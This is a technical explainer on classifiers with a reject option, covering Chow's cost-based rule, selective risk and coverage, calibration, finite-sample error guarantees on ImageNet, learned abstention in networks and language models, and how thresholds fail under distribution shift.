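# How classifiers decline to answer: confidence thresholds, truth intervals and structural refusal compared

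## What it means for a classifier to decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might sort photographs by the animal they show, read handwritten digits, or mark a statement as true or false. Most classifiers return a label for every input, however poor the evidence. A classifier with a reject option can instead return no label, which researchers interchangeably call abstention, rejection or refusal. The input then goes to a person, to a slower system, or back to the user with a request to rephrase.

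The idea dates from early machines for reading business documents. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation described a system for recognising numerals and symbols printed in magnetic ink. Worn printing and electrical noise distorted the signal, so Chow's design had one channel for each character and another for rejection. In the paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow also weighted mistakes by their consequences, because reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine.

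### From scores to a label

The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score per label, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that label k receives

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

The results are positive and add up to 1, like probabilities. The usual decision rule, argmax, returns the label with the largest value. That value is also the confidence score that takes the least computation, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compares it with four others on a ten-class image classifier.

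Suppose the logits for a photograph are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and argmax returns "cat". This procedure returns an animal for every input, even a photograph of a teapot, because a finite list always has a largest entry (a fixed convention breaks ties). Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which could be a warning sign. Subtracting 10 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division. If uniformly low logits meant that the picture resembled no animal, the probabilities would not show it.

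A classifier that can decline to answer needs an extra output symbol, which *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) writes as ⊥. It also needs a second decision. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) describe the system as a pair of functions, one that picks the label and a selection function that determines whether that label is output.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) explains that the selection function can go before the classifier, where it filters out odd inputs, or after it, where it uses the classifier's confidence. A single model can also learn both to classify and to refuse, with refusal as one more output. The choice can matter even in very simple problems. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) constructs a two-label problem in which one straight line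 separates predictable inputs from those with random labels, and another separates the two labels among the predictable inputs. A linear classifier with a separate linear rejector solves this problem exactly, but a linear classifier with refusal added as a third label does not, unless a more complex function computes the score for refusal.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Accuracy alone does not fully describe the performance of a classifier that can decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs. The example below uses ten invented predictions, few enough to check by hand.

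| Photo | Predicted label | True label | Confidence | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | cat | cat | 0.9 | yes |
| 2 | dog | dog | 0.9 | yes |
| 3 | dog | fox | 0.9 | no |
| 4 | cat | cat | 0.9 | yes |
| 5 | fox | fox | 0.9 | yes |
| 6 | dog | dog | 0.6 | yes |
| 7 | cat | fox | 0.6 | no |
| 8 | fox | fox | 0.6 | yes |
| 9 | dog | cat | 0.6 | no |
| 10 | cat | cat | 0.6 | yes |

If the system answers everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 3 in 10, or 30%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.9, it labels photos 1 to 5, so coverage falls to 50% and selective risk to 1 in 5, or 20%. At a threshold of 0.95 it answers nothing, and selective risk has no value because there are no answers to divide by. Gogulapati reports such cases as undefined, never as zero. This is the right convention because a zero would make a system that never answers look perfect.

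Neither risk nor coverage is very informative without the other. Raising the confidence threshold from low to high traces the risk–coverage curve, a term used in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) and much other work. A good confidence score keeps risk low at every level of coverage.

Calibration is a property of the confidence scores themselves: agreement between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration. Of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability of a correct label given a stated confidence of p should equal p, for every p between 0 and 1. In the table, the predictions at 0.6 are right 3 times in 5, which matches. Those at 0.9 are right 4 times in 5, which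 is 0.1 too few. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages these gaps weighted by group size: half of 0.1 plus half of 0, or 0.05. (Five predictions are far too few to prove anything, of course. A classifier that was truly right 90% of the time would make at least one mistake in five on about 41% of occasions.)

A badly calibrated score can still be useful. If every confidence in the table and the threshold were halved, the system would answer the same five photos and make the same single error. Only the ranking of the scores matters for drawing a risk–coverage curve. Calibration matters when someone wants to derive the threshold from how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

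### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 10, a refusal 1 and a correct answer nothing. The units could be euros or minutes of a clerk's time. Suppose the best available label is right with probability p. Answering then costs 0 with probability p and 10 with probability 1 − p, an average of 10(1 − p). Refusing costs 1 whatever the truth is. Answering is therefore worthwhile when

10(1 − p) ≤ 1, that is, 1 − p ≤ 0.1, that is, p ≥ 0.9.

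At exactly 0.9, answering and refusing have the same expected penalty, so either will do. In general, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 minus the ratio of the penalty for a refusal to the penalty for an error. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule for two classes, where the system refuses whenever the larger of the two probabilities falls below a threshold set by the relative penalties. The larger probability is always at least one half, so the system should never refuse if the penalty for a refusal is more than half the penalty for an error.

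Chow showed in a second paper in 1970 that the threshold is also the rate at which additional refusals remove errors. Among inputs with an error probability of 0.1, ten refusals remove one error on average, so the rule breaks even there if an error counts as ten times as bad as a refusal. Among inputs with an error probability of 0.01, removing one error takes a hundred refusals on average. As the threshold falls, each additional refusal removes fewer errors, and removing the last few can require refusing most inputs.

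Exam scoring can lead to the same rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper on why text-generating AI systems state falsehoods, proposes tests that give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and answering gains p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.9. Compared with a correct answer, a refusal loses 1 point and an error loses 10, the same losses as above. Ordinary accuracy scoring has no penalty for mistakes, so the threshold drops to 0 and guessing is always the best policy.

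Sometimes an error and a refusal can't be measured in the same units, as when one is an injury and the other a delay. A designer can then fix a maximum selective risk and seek the largest coverage, or fix a minimum coverage and seek the smallest risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same form of solution as the cost-based version. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, answers if that loss is below a cut-off, and refuses if it is above. Only the method of finding the cut-off differs, except that the classifier may need to decide at random whether to answer inputs that fall exactly on it.

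All of this assumes that p is the real probability of being right. Suppose a stated 0.9 is right only 80% of the time. The rule permits an answer because the expected cost appears to be 1, but the true average is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Over a hundred such inputs, answering would cost about 200 and refusing would cost 100. The table shows the same failure on a small scale. Answering all ten photos costs 30, for three errors. Applying the 0.9 threshold costs 15, for one error and five refusals. Refusing everything would have cost 10. Underconfidence also raises costs. If a stated 0.8 is really right 95% of the time, each refusal costs 1 when an answer would have cost 0.5 on average.

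The probabilities don't have to be fully calibrated, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96; the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. When it doesn't, Chow's rule is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate threshold for each class, which lets a designer set a higher one for a label with inflated scores. How often this is necessary depends on the model, so a designer has to measure how well calibrated the model is. Guo and colleagues found that the accurate image networks of 2017 were overconfident, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found some newer families both highly accurate and well calibrated.

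### Ambiguity, ignorance and inputs without meaning

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show why it is low. One possible reason is ambiguity, which means that the evidence supports more than one label. For example, half of all readers might call a handwritten stroke a 1 and the other half a 7, even though the whole stroke is visible. Collecting more labelled digits would only confirm the even split.

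A system might be asked whether a certain minor official was born in the first half of the year when its training data never mention the birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses birthdays as an example because no pattern lets anyone work them out from other facts. The system is uncertain because it lacks a fact that a single line in an obituary would supply. A sensible probability is still about 0.5, as it was for the stroke, so a confidence threshold treats the two cases alike.

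Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar distinction between "ambiguity rejection" and "novelty rejection", which is for inputs too unlike the training examples. But their ambiguity category also includes cases where the model is too simple to represent the true pattern, such as when it draws a straight boundary where the real one curves. They point out that novelty rejection is difficult for many classifiers because they learn only how probable each label is given an input, not how common such inputs are. Their confidence therefore doesn't reliably show when an input is far from everything in the training data.

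A calculator cannot parse the string "3 + × 8", so the string has no value to be uncertain about. This differs from ambiguity or missing facts, and assigning the string any probability, even 0.5, would be a category mistake.

### Missing facts and unreadable sentences

How a system treats missing facts depends on whether it makes the closed-world or the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that is neither given nor derivable counts as false. For example, if an airline timetable lists no direct flight from Oslo to Lima, there is none. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement is unknown. A patient whose file has no entry about penicillin may still be allergic to it, and a program that read the blank as "no allergy" could do serious harm.

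In both cases, a statement can be derivable without being written down. If the file records an allergy to all antibiotics in the penicillin family, and a drug list places amoxicillin in that family, then an allergy to amoxicillin follows. An open-world system can derive a statement, derive its negation, or derive neither. If it can derive neither, it has a reason to refuse, whereas a closed-world system answers "no".

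For unreadable input the relevant tools are a grammar and a parser. A grammar is a finite set of rules that determine which strings are well formed and how their parts fit together. Here is a tiny one for questions to a travel database:

- Question → "how many" Thing "in" Place
- Thing → "hotels" or "museums"
- Place → "Oslo" or "Lima"

A parser is a program that searches for a way to build a given string from the grammar's rules. For "how many hotels in Lima", it starts from Question, matches "how many", takes "hotels" as the Thing, matches "in", and takes "Lima" as the Place. This sequence of steps is a derivation, which the program can convert into a database query. "How many Lima in hotels" has no derivation, but neither does "what's the number of hotels in Lima", which is easy to understand. A failed parse shows only that the string is outside the grammar, and a narrow grammar excludes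 many meaningful questions as well as nonsense. Larger grammars can also give one sentence several derivations with different meanings. In "hotels near museums with gardens", either the hotels or the museums may have the gardens.

### Three policies for refusing

A confidence threshold is the policy that Chow's rule justifies. The system computes a single score for its preferred label and refuses whenever that score is below a set value, regardless of why it is low. The score may be the largest softmax probability or some other measure, and the threshold may come from costs or from a target error rate.

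Interval abstention replaces the single number with a lower and an upper bound on truth or probability. The system refuses when the bounds don't settle the answer. For a true-or-false question, it might answer "true" if the lower bound is at least 0.9, answer "false" if the upper bound is at most 0.1, and decline otherwise. The ambiguous stroke would have both bounds near 0.5 for the label "7", while the unrecorded birthday could have bounds of 0 and 1. The width of the interval therefore distinguishes two cases that could both get a single score of 0.5. The bounds can come from a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that the system treats as possible. A label's bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities that these distributions give it.

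A system refuses structurally when the input has no valid representation or derivation in it, for example because the parser finds no reading or the rules yield no proof. One paper on a business data assistant with a fixed set of question forms contrasts this structural abstention with statistical abstention. Structural refusal doesn't involve estimating confidence, so no threshold needs tuning, and a high score can't get a persuasive but unreadable question accepted. However, the check covers only form, so "How many hotels in Lima" passes even when the hotel table is five years out of date.

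## A confidence threshold with a guaranteed error rate, tested on ImageNet

A designer who cannot say how much worse an error is than a refusal can set a maximum selective risk instead. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) brought this approach to deep networks. Its method looks for a confidence threshold that keeps a trained classifier's selective risk below the chosen maximum, with a stated probability.

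### Finding the threshold

The user supplies a trained classifier, a target error rate, a small number δ (the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails) and a labelled sample not used in training. The confidence score is the largest softmax probability, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the most popular of the scores that use only the classifier's output.

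Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried Monte Carlo dropout, a score that takes more computation. It runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the simple score had an error rate of about 10% at 60% coverage, compared with more than 20% for dropout.

The search for a threshold then works like looking up a word in a dictionary:

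1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence.
2. Put the threshold at the middle example and count the errors among the examples at or above it.
3. Convert that count into an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold so that the system answers more. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat with the half of the list that remains.

A sample of 25,000 examples needs only 15 rounds. Step 3 matters because the error rate in a sample is only an estimate, and a bad threshold can look good by chance.

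### From an error count to a guarantee

Suppose a designer fixes one threshold in advance. In the labelled sample, 300 examples score above it, and the classifier gets all 300 right. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is b, the chance of seeing no error in 300 independent examples is (1 − b)^300. For b = 1% this comes to 0.049, so a classifier with a true error rate of 1% would produce such a clean sample slightly less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − b)^300 = 0.05 gives b = 0.0099. The designer can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate is at most about 1.0%. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of error-free answers.)

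When the sample does contain errors, the same reasoning needs a longer sum. With k errors among m accepted examples, the bound is the value of b that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is b. Statisticians know the result as the Clopper–Pearson bound. A single error among the 300 examples would raise it from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

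The 95% confidence level describes the procedure for calculating the bound. If many designers each drew their own sample and calculated a bound, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true error rate. The calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the sample, so the bound is not guaranteed under distribution shift.

Trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee, because any threshold can look better than it is by chance, and picking the best-looking one tends to favour those that do. If a designer tried 20 thresholds, each with an independent 5% chance of a misleading result, there would be a 64% chance of at least one misleading result. In practice the results overlap, because the same examples count towards several thresholds, but a guarantee has to hold in the worst case. The usual remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. A search through 1,000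 examples takes ten rounds, so δ is 0.5% for each round instead of 5%. The same 300 error-free answers then give a bound of about 1.75%, and bringing it back to 1% requires 528 error-free answers.

Gogulapati needed more evidence because the comparison covered five confidence scores, 21 candidate thresholds for each and three sample sizes, or 315 rules in all. Establishing an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 error-free answers with one fixed threshold, but 171 with 315 rules. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not meet the 5% target. Even with 1,000 images, the correction for the number of rules left a wide margin below the target. With a threshold on entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities spread over the labels, the classifier answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong.

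The longer list's one advantage is that Gogulapati fixed every candidate threshold before looking at the calibration labels. The 2017 search picks each new threshold based on the errors it has already counted, but its proof sketch applies the bound for a fixed threshold at every round. Strictly speaking, using the bound this way requires a larger correction.

### What the method achieved on ImageNet

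The ImageNet task has 1,000 categories, some very similar, such as closely related dog breeds. Researchers therefore often report top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the true category is among the classifier's five best guesses. Top-1 error counts only the best guess. Geifman and El-Yaniv set thresholds on about 25,000 labelled images and tested them on another 25,000. They used δ = 0.001, which gives a stated confidence of 99.9%.

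Their best-known result, from the 50-layer image network ResNet-50, is a guaranteed top-5 error of 2% at almost 60% coverage. VGG-16, an older network, reached 53.5% coverage at the same target. The table gives some of the ResNet-50 results on the test images.

| Task | Target error | Coverage | Error among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-5 | 1% | 38.1% | 0.85% |
| Top-5 | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |
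| Top-5 | 5% | 88.5% | 4.64% |
| Top-1 | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
| Top-1 | 5% | 48.8% | 4.74% |
| Top-1 | 10% | 65.0% | 9.88% |

Cutting top-5 error from 5% to 1% reduces coverage by more than half. If the user needs one correct label instead of a shortlist of five, the classifier has to refuse about three in four images to meet a 2% error target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv reported results for 38 combinations of task and target error, across two ImageNet networks and two smaller image collections, and the test error was below the target in every one. But the published bounds look too tight. For the 2% result, the threshold accepted about 14,850 of the labelled images, and the network misclassified 1.81% of them. Putting those numbers into the formula above, with δ split over 15 rounds, gives a bound of roughly 2.3%, not the published 2.0%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the thresholds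 worked on ImageNet, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 99.9%.

The guarantee also covers only the error rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that such methods do not certify how often the system will answer, and proposes a certificate that covers both rates. The 2017 procedure is still used, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

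### Guarantees on average and guarantees with high probability

A system can refuse less often if the user accepts a weaker guarantee. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that use a calibration sample to keep the average loss on the next input below a target. The original version works only if raising the threshold can never increase the loss, but a higher threshold can increase selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. If one of ten accepted answers is wrong, the error rate is 10%, and a slightly higher threshold that removes one correct answer raises it to 1 in 9, or 11%.

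*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extended the approach to such cases. For a 10% target, the calculation amounts to a sum in which each wrong answer adds 0.9, each correct answer subtracts 0.1 and each refusal counts as 0. The error rate among answers is at most 10% exactly when the total is zero or less. The algorithm picks the lowest threshold that achieves this on the calibration sample.

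How far the real error rate can exceed the target depends on how much removing one example from the sample moves the threshold. If most errors have low confidence, the error rate crosses the target at a clear point and the threshold hardly moves. If errors are scattered across all scores, the error rate can hover around the target, and removing one example may move the threshold a lot.

Angelopoulos tested three ways to set the threshold on ImageNet, using a ResNet-152 network, 1,000 calibration examples and a target accuracy of 90%. He repeated the experiment on 100 random resamplings of the data.

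- The unadjusted conformal method refused least. Its accuracy came out very slightly below 90%.
- A corrected version lowered the permitted error rate by 0.6 percentage points, the estimated effect of unstable thresholds. Its accuracy was slightly above 90%.
- Learn-then-Test, an older method with a high-probability guarantee, was much more conservative, and its results varied more from one sample to the next.

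The correction relies on an estimate from repeated resampling. Angelopoulos does not prove that this estimate is reliable, leaving the proof to future work. Here the correction was so small that it made little practical difference.

A guarantee on average can hold even when many individual systems exceed the target error rate. Suppose 100 hospitals each draw a calibration sample and set a threshold for 10% error, and 50 end up with a true error rate of 7% and 50 with 13%. If they all answer equally many cases, the average is 10%, so the guarantee holds. A guarantee with 90% probability would not permit this, because only about ten of the 100 hospitals should end up above the target. The average might satisfy a company that runs all 100 systems, but it doesn't help patients at a hospital whose sample was unlucky. The 2017 method aims for the high-probability guarantee, which is one reason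 it refuses more often.

### Why ranking matters more than calibration

These methods set the threshold by counting errors in a labelled sample, so their scores must rank answers well but don't have to be calibrated. Geifman and El-Yaniv make this point to defend softmax scores, which other researchers had criticised as poor probabilities.

A bad ranking is harder to repair. When a wrong answer scores higher than most of the right answers, any threshold that excludes it also excludes those right answers. The classifier in the previous section's ten-photo example was right about seven photos, so a perfect ranking would have let it answer 70% of the photos without error. But it labelled a fox as a dog with a confidence of 0.9, and no threshold could remove that mistake without also removing four correct answers.

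Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far real systems fall short of this ideal in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They compared several confidence scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, using three network designs. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration method that divides all logits by one constant, made the probabilities more accurate but barely improved the trade-off between errors and refusals. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the trade-off most, because the networks' predictions differ on hard images and averaging them changes how the images are ranked by confidence.

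Temperature scaling mostly preserves the ranking, but it can reorder some inputs when there are three or more labels. Suppose one image gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gets 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first image ranks higher. Halving the temperature squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top scores become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second image now ranks higher. Rabanser and Papernot found that this reordering brings only small gains. Some calibration methods harm the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, gives the same score to every input within a range, so it erases the ranking within that range.

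Even without Chow's rule, calibration matters when someone uses the confidence value itself, such as a doctor who weighs a reported confidence of 0.95 against a laboratory result. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, warn that a selective classifier can be more accurate on average and still let through wrong predictions with high confidence. Knowing that the overall error rate is 2% does little to help the doctor judge whether this particular 0.95 is reliable.

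### Training a network to refuse

The 2017 method adds refusal to a classifier already trained to label every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv suspected that training the classifier and the refusal rule together would work better. They compared this to an exam in which students may choose five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably score higher than one who has to study all ten.

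In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) built a network on this principle. A shared body of layers feeds three outputs. The first predicts the label, the second gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the system answers, and the third also predicts the label but is used only during training. The designer chooses a target coverage, say 80%. Training minimises the error on accepted examples, with a penalty that grows with the square of any shortfall in coverage. Without the penalty, the network could avoid nearly all errors by refusing nearly everything. The third output has to predict the label of every training example, including those the network would refuse. This prevents the network from settling on a convenient subset of examples before it has learned useful features.

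On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, SelectiveNet had a lower error rate than a softmax threshold at every level of coverage below 100%. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for the threshold. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%, or about 22 and 29 errors in 7,000 answers on the 10,000 test images. The advantage was larger on photographs of cats and dogs, where SelectiveNet roughly halved the error rate at 80% coverage. On house numbers, the two methods had the same error rate at 95% coverage.

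Coverage on new images can miss the target. One network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of them. Setting the threshold on a separate, unlabeled sample corrects this. Changing the target after training can also reduce accuracy. A network trained for 70% coverage and then adjusted to 90% had an error rate of 2.65%, compared with 2.43% for one trained for 90% from the start.

Training also changed the classifier, so these results don't show that the network learned a better way to decide when to refuse. Geifman and El-Yaniv plotted the network's internal features and found that refused images of different categories were poorly separated. They suggested that the network was reserving its capacity for the images it would answer. Other researchers later used the classifier's own scores, instead of a separately learned selection score, to choose which inputs to answer, and got better results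 at every coverage level and on every dataset they tried. Much of the benefit of learned refusal therefore seems to come from a better classifier.

### The same result for language models

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects in language models that answer factual questions. A developer can train such a model to write "I don't know", or can withhold any answer whose confidence is too low without changing the model. Studies of trained abstention often report only one score, which can mislead. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy makes fewer errors overall than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the two approaches at equal coverage.

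A system can make fewer errors at the same coverage by correcting wrong answers or by getting better at choosing which answers to withhold. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. The remaining 60 answers contain 10 errors, or 16.7%. If training corrects three of those errors, the rate falls to 7 in 60, or 11.7%, even though the system is no better at choosing what to withhold.

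The main comparison was with TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model had got 84.3% wrong on average. The figure was 59.5% for questions withheld using a simple confidence score based on word probabilities, and 84.6% using semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. With semantic entropy, the original model therefore chose what to withhold just as well as TruthRL. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly.

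Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and added a threshold afterwards. They took the confidence score from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. At equal coverage, this combination had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was about 5 points, while TruthRL did slightly better on average on the other two models. The combination beat two other abstention-training methods by 8.1 and 9.4 points.

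A developer can also adjust coverage by changing the threshold. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. However, accuracy training sometimes made the model's confidence signals less informative, especially for the Llama model, so a developer should refit the probe after such training.

### When one class has most of the errors

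An overall error rate averages over all classes, so it can hide a high error rate in a small one. Suppose a system labels 1,000 scans, 950 of them healthy and 50 showing a tumour. It gets every healthy scan right but misses 20 tumours. Its overall error rate is 2%, but its error rate on tumours is 40%. Raising the threshold may not help if the missed tumours look healthy and get high confidence scores.

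The ImageNet guarantee has this limitation too. A sample of 25,000 images contains about 25 from each of the 1,000 categories. Even if the system classified all 25 images in a category correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for that category would be 11.3% at 95% confidence, far above the overall target of 2%.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) sets a separate error limit for each of two classes. The method learns a region for each label. If the classes are sick and healthy patients and both limits are 5%, the "sick" region must contain at least 95% of sick patients, and the "healthy" region at least 95% of healthy ones. An input in only one region gets that region's label, and an input in both gets no answer. Training makes the overlap as small as possible. A classifier that always answers may not be able to meet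 both limits, because moving the boundary to catch more sick patients also misclassifies more healthy ones.

How often the method has to refuse depends heavily on the data. Kalan and colleagues tested it on 310 patients with normal or diseased spines, with an error limit of 5% for each class. Their best version refused 26% of test cases on average, compared with 35% for a method from 2014. Its average error was 4.7% in one class and 5.4% in the other, which is slightly over the limit. It refused 43% of cases on simulated telescope data, but less than 1% on brain recordings from one person.

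These limits count errors as a share of everyone in the class, including people for whom the system gives no answer. Suppose it gives no answer for 80 of 100 sick patients, labels 16 correctly and calls 4 healthy. The class error is 4%, which is within the limit, but 4 of its 20 answers about sick patients (20%) are wrong. A designer who wants to limit this second rate can apply the binomial bound to only the sick patients who receive an answer. Showing that the rate is below 1% would then require 299 such patients with no errors, and the spine dataset contains only 210 patients with disease.

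## Confidence thresholds on changed images and on questions without an answer

The guarantees described so far assume that future inputs come from the same source as the labelled sample. But in use, a lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or people ask questions nobody anticipated. Confident answers may then be wrong more often than they were in the sample. Some of the new questions may have no right answer, which a score for the correctness of answers is not designed to detect.

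### Softmax confidence and feature distance on clean images

Before its last layer, an image network converts each picture into a list of numbers called features. Similar pictures usually get similar features, so an unfamiliar picture might have features far from those of the training examples even when its softmax confidence is high. Gogulapati built ShiftGuard to test whether measuring this distance improves on softmax confidence.

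Gogulapati trained an 18-layer network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and then froze it, so that all five scores applied to the same predictions. The network labelled 92.9% of 10,000 test images correctly. The distance score measures how far an image's 512 features lie from the average for the predicted class. Two other scores combine signals through logistic regression, which turns several numbers into one probability.

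| Score | Errors in the 5,000 most trusted answers | Coverage at a 5% error target | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest softmax probability | 8 | 84.8% | 2.06% |
| Entropy | 8 | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Softmax and entropy | 8 | 84.8% | 2.05% |
| Feature distance | 48 | 62.0% | 1.65% |
| All three | 34 | 80.6% | 2.21% |

Adding distance to the confidence scores made them worse. Most confident answers have almost identical scores, and Gogulapati suggests, without having tested it, that the tiny differences between them may still help to rank them until a noisier signal changes the order.

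Despite its name, ShiftGuard includes no experiment with shifted images, so the table covers only clean ones. The code can corrupt images, but the list of corruptions for this run was empty. Gogulapati warns against treating the name as evidence.

### Clean thresholds on corrupted images

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) includes such a test on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs altered by 15 types of artificial corruption at five levels of severity. The system returns every label that clears a threshold set on clean images. If no label clears it, the answer is empty, which is in effect a refusal. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows the share of non-empty answers that left out the true label.

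| Corruption | Severity | Images refused | Answers without the true label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 3 | 6% | 10% |
| Brightness | 5 | 10% | 17% |
| Fog | 5 | 26% | 51% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 50% | 54% |
| Elastic distortion | 5 | 16% | 68% |
| Reduced contrast | 5 | 76% | 78% |

With very low contrast, the system refused three quarters of the images, so the threshold limited the number of wrong answers, although most of the remaining answers were wrong. Elastic distortion, which stretches small patches of the picture, is more worrying because the system refused only 16% of those images, and more than two thirds of its answers left out the true label.

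Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, can rise on changed images even if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as it did on clean images. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of a classifier's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. On 1,000 clean images with 900 right answers, it accepts 810 right and 20 wrong, so the selective risk is 2.4%. If fog cuts the number of right answers to 500, the same threshold accepts 450 right and 100 wrong, and the selective risk rises to 18%.

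In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured how well scores ranked right answers above wrong ones on five frozen ImageNet networks, using images that included corrupted photographs, drawings and naturally difficult pictures. One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random ranking. For softmax confidence on ViT-B/16, a widely used network, AUROC was 0.88 on clean images and averaged 0.85 across 77 shifted test sets. Rabanser and Papernot found a clearer decline, with the gap between their classifiers and a perfect ranking widening as corruption increased. They also tested cancer detection on data from a hospital system absent from training.

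Feature distance was unreliable here too. The distance to the nearest training examples, a standard version, scored 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Shin and Kim got better results by removing the main directions in which the features vary, which mostly carry information already in softmax confidence. They then measured the distance to training examples of the predicted class and combined it with softmax confidence. The combination matched or beat softmax alone in 382 of 385 comparisons, but the average gain in AUROC was under 0.001 on ViT-B/16 and about 0.009 on the network with the most room for improvement. The combination also cannot flag a shifted image whose features look typical of the wrong class.

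Another option is to alter the image slightly and check whether the label changes. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tried six mild changes, including rotation and blur. On clean images, this was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors. It helped with noisy images, but not with kinds of shift the detector hadn't been trained on.

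### Why a guarantee does not carry over

The bound in the previous section limits only the average error rate in the population from which the sample was drawn. Suppose that 95% of accepted answers are for daytime photographs, with an error rate of 1%, and 5% are for night photographs, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is just under 2%. If night photographs make up half of accepted answers in winter, the overall rate rises to 10.5%, even with the same classifier and threshold.

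In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) separated this effect from any weakness in the bound. They simulated six groups of data with different error rates and set thresholds meant to keep selective risk below 10% with 90% confidence. When the calibration and test data each contained a mix of all six groups, none of 100 runs exceeded the limit. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, 27 of 100 runs did. Average coverage was similar, at 64% and 62%, so the refusal rate gave little indication of the extra risk.

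They also tested a detector of AI-generated images, calibrating it on four image generators and testing it on three others. Only 6% of runs exceeded the 20% limit, which is within the 10% that the guarantee allows. But in a larger set of runs, the detector always exceeded the limit when the test data included all three of the hardest generators, and never did when the data included at most one of them.

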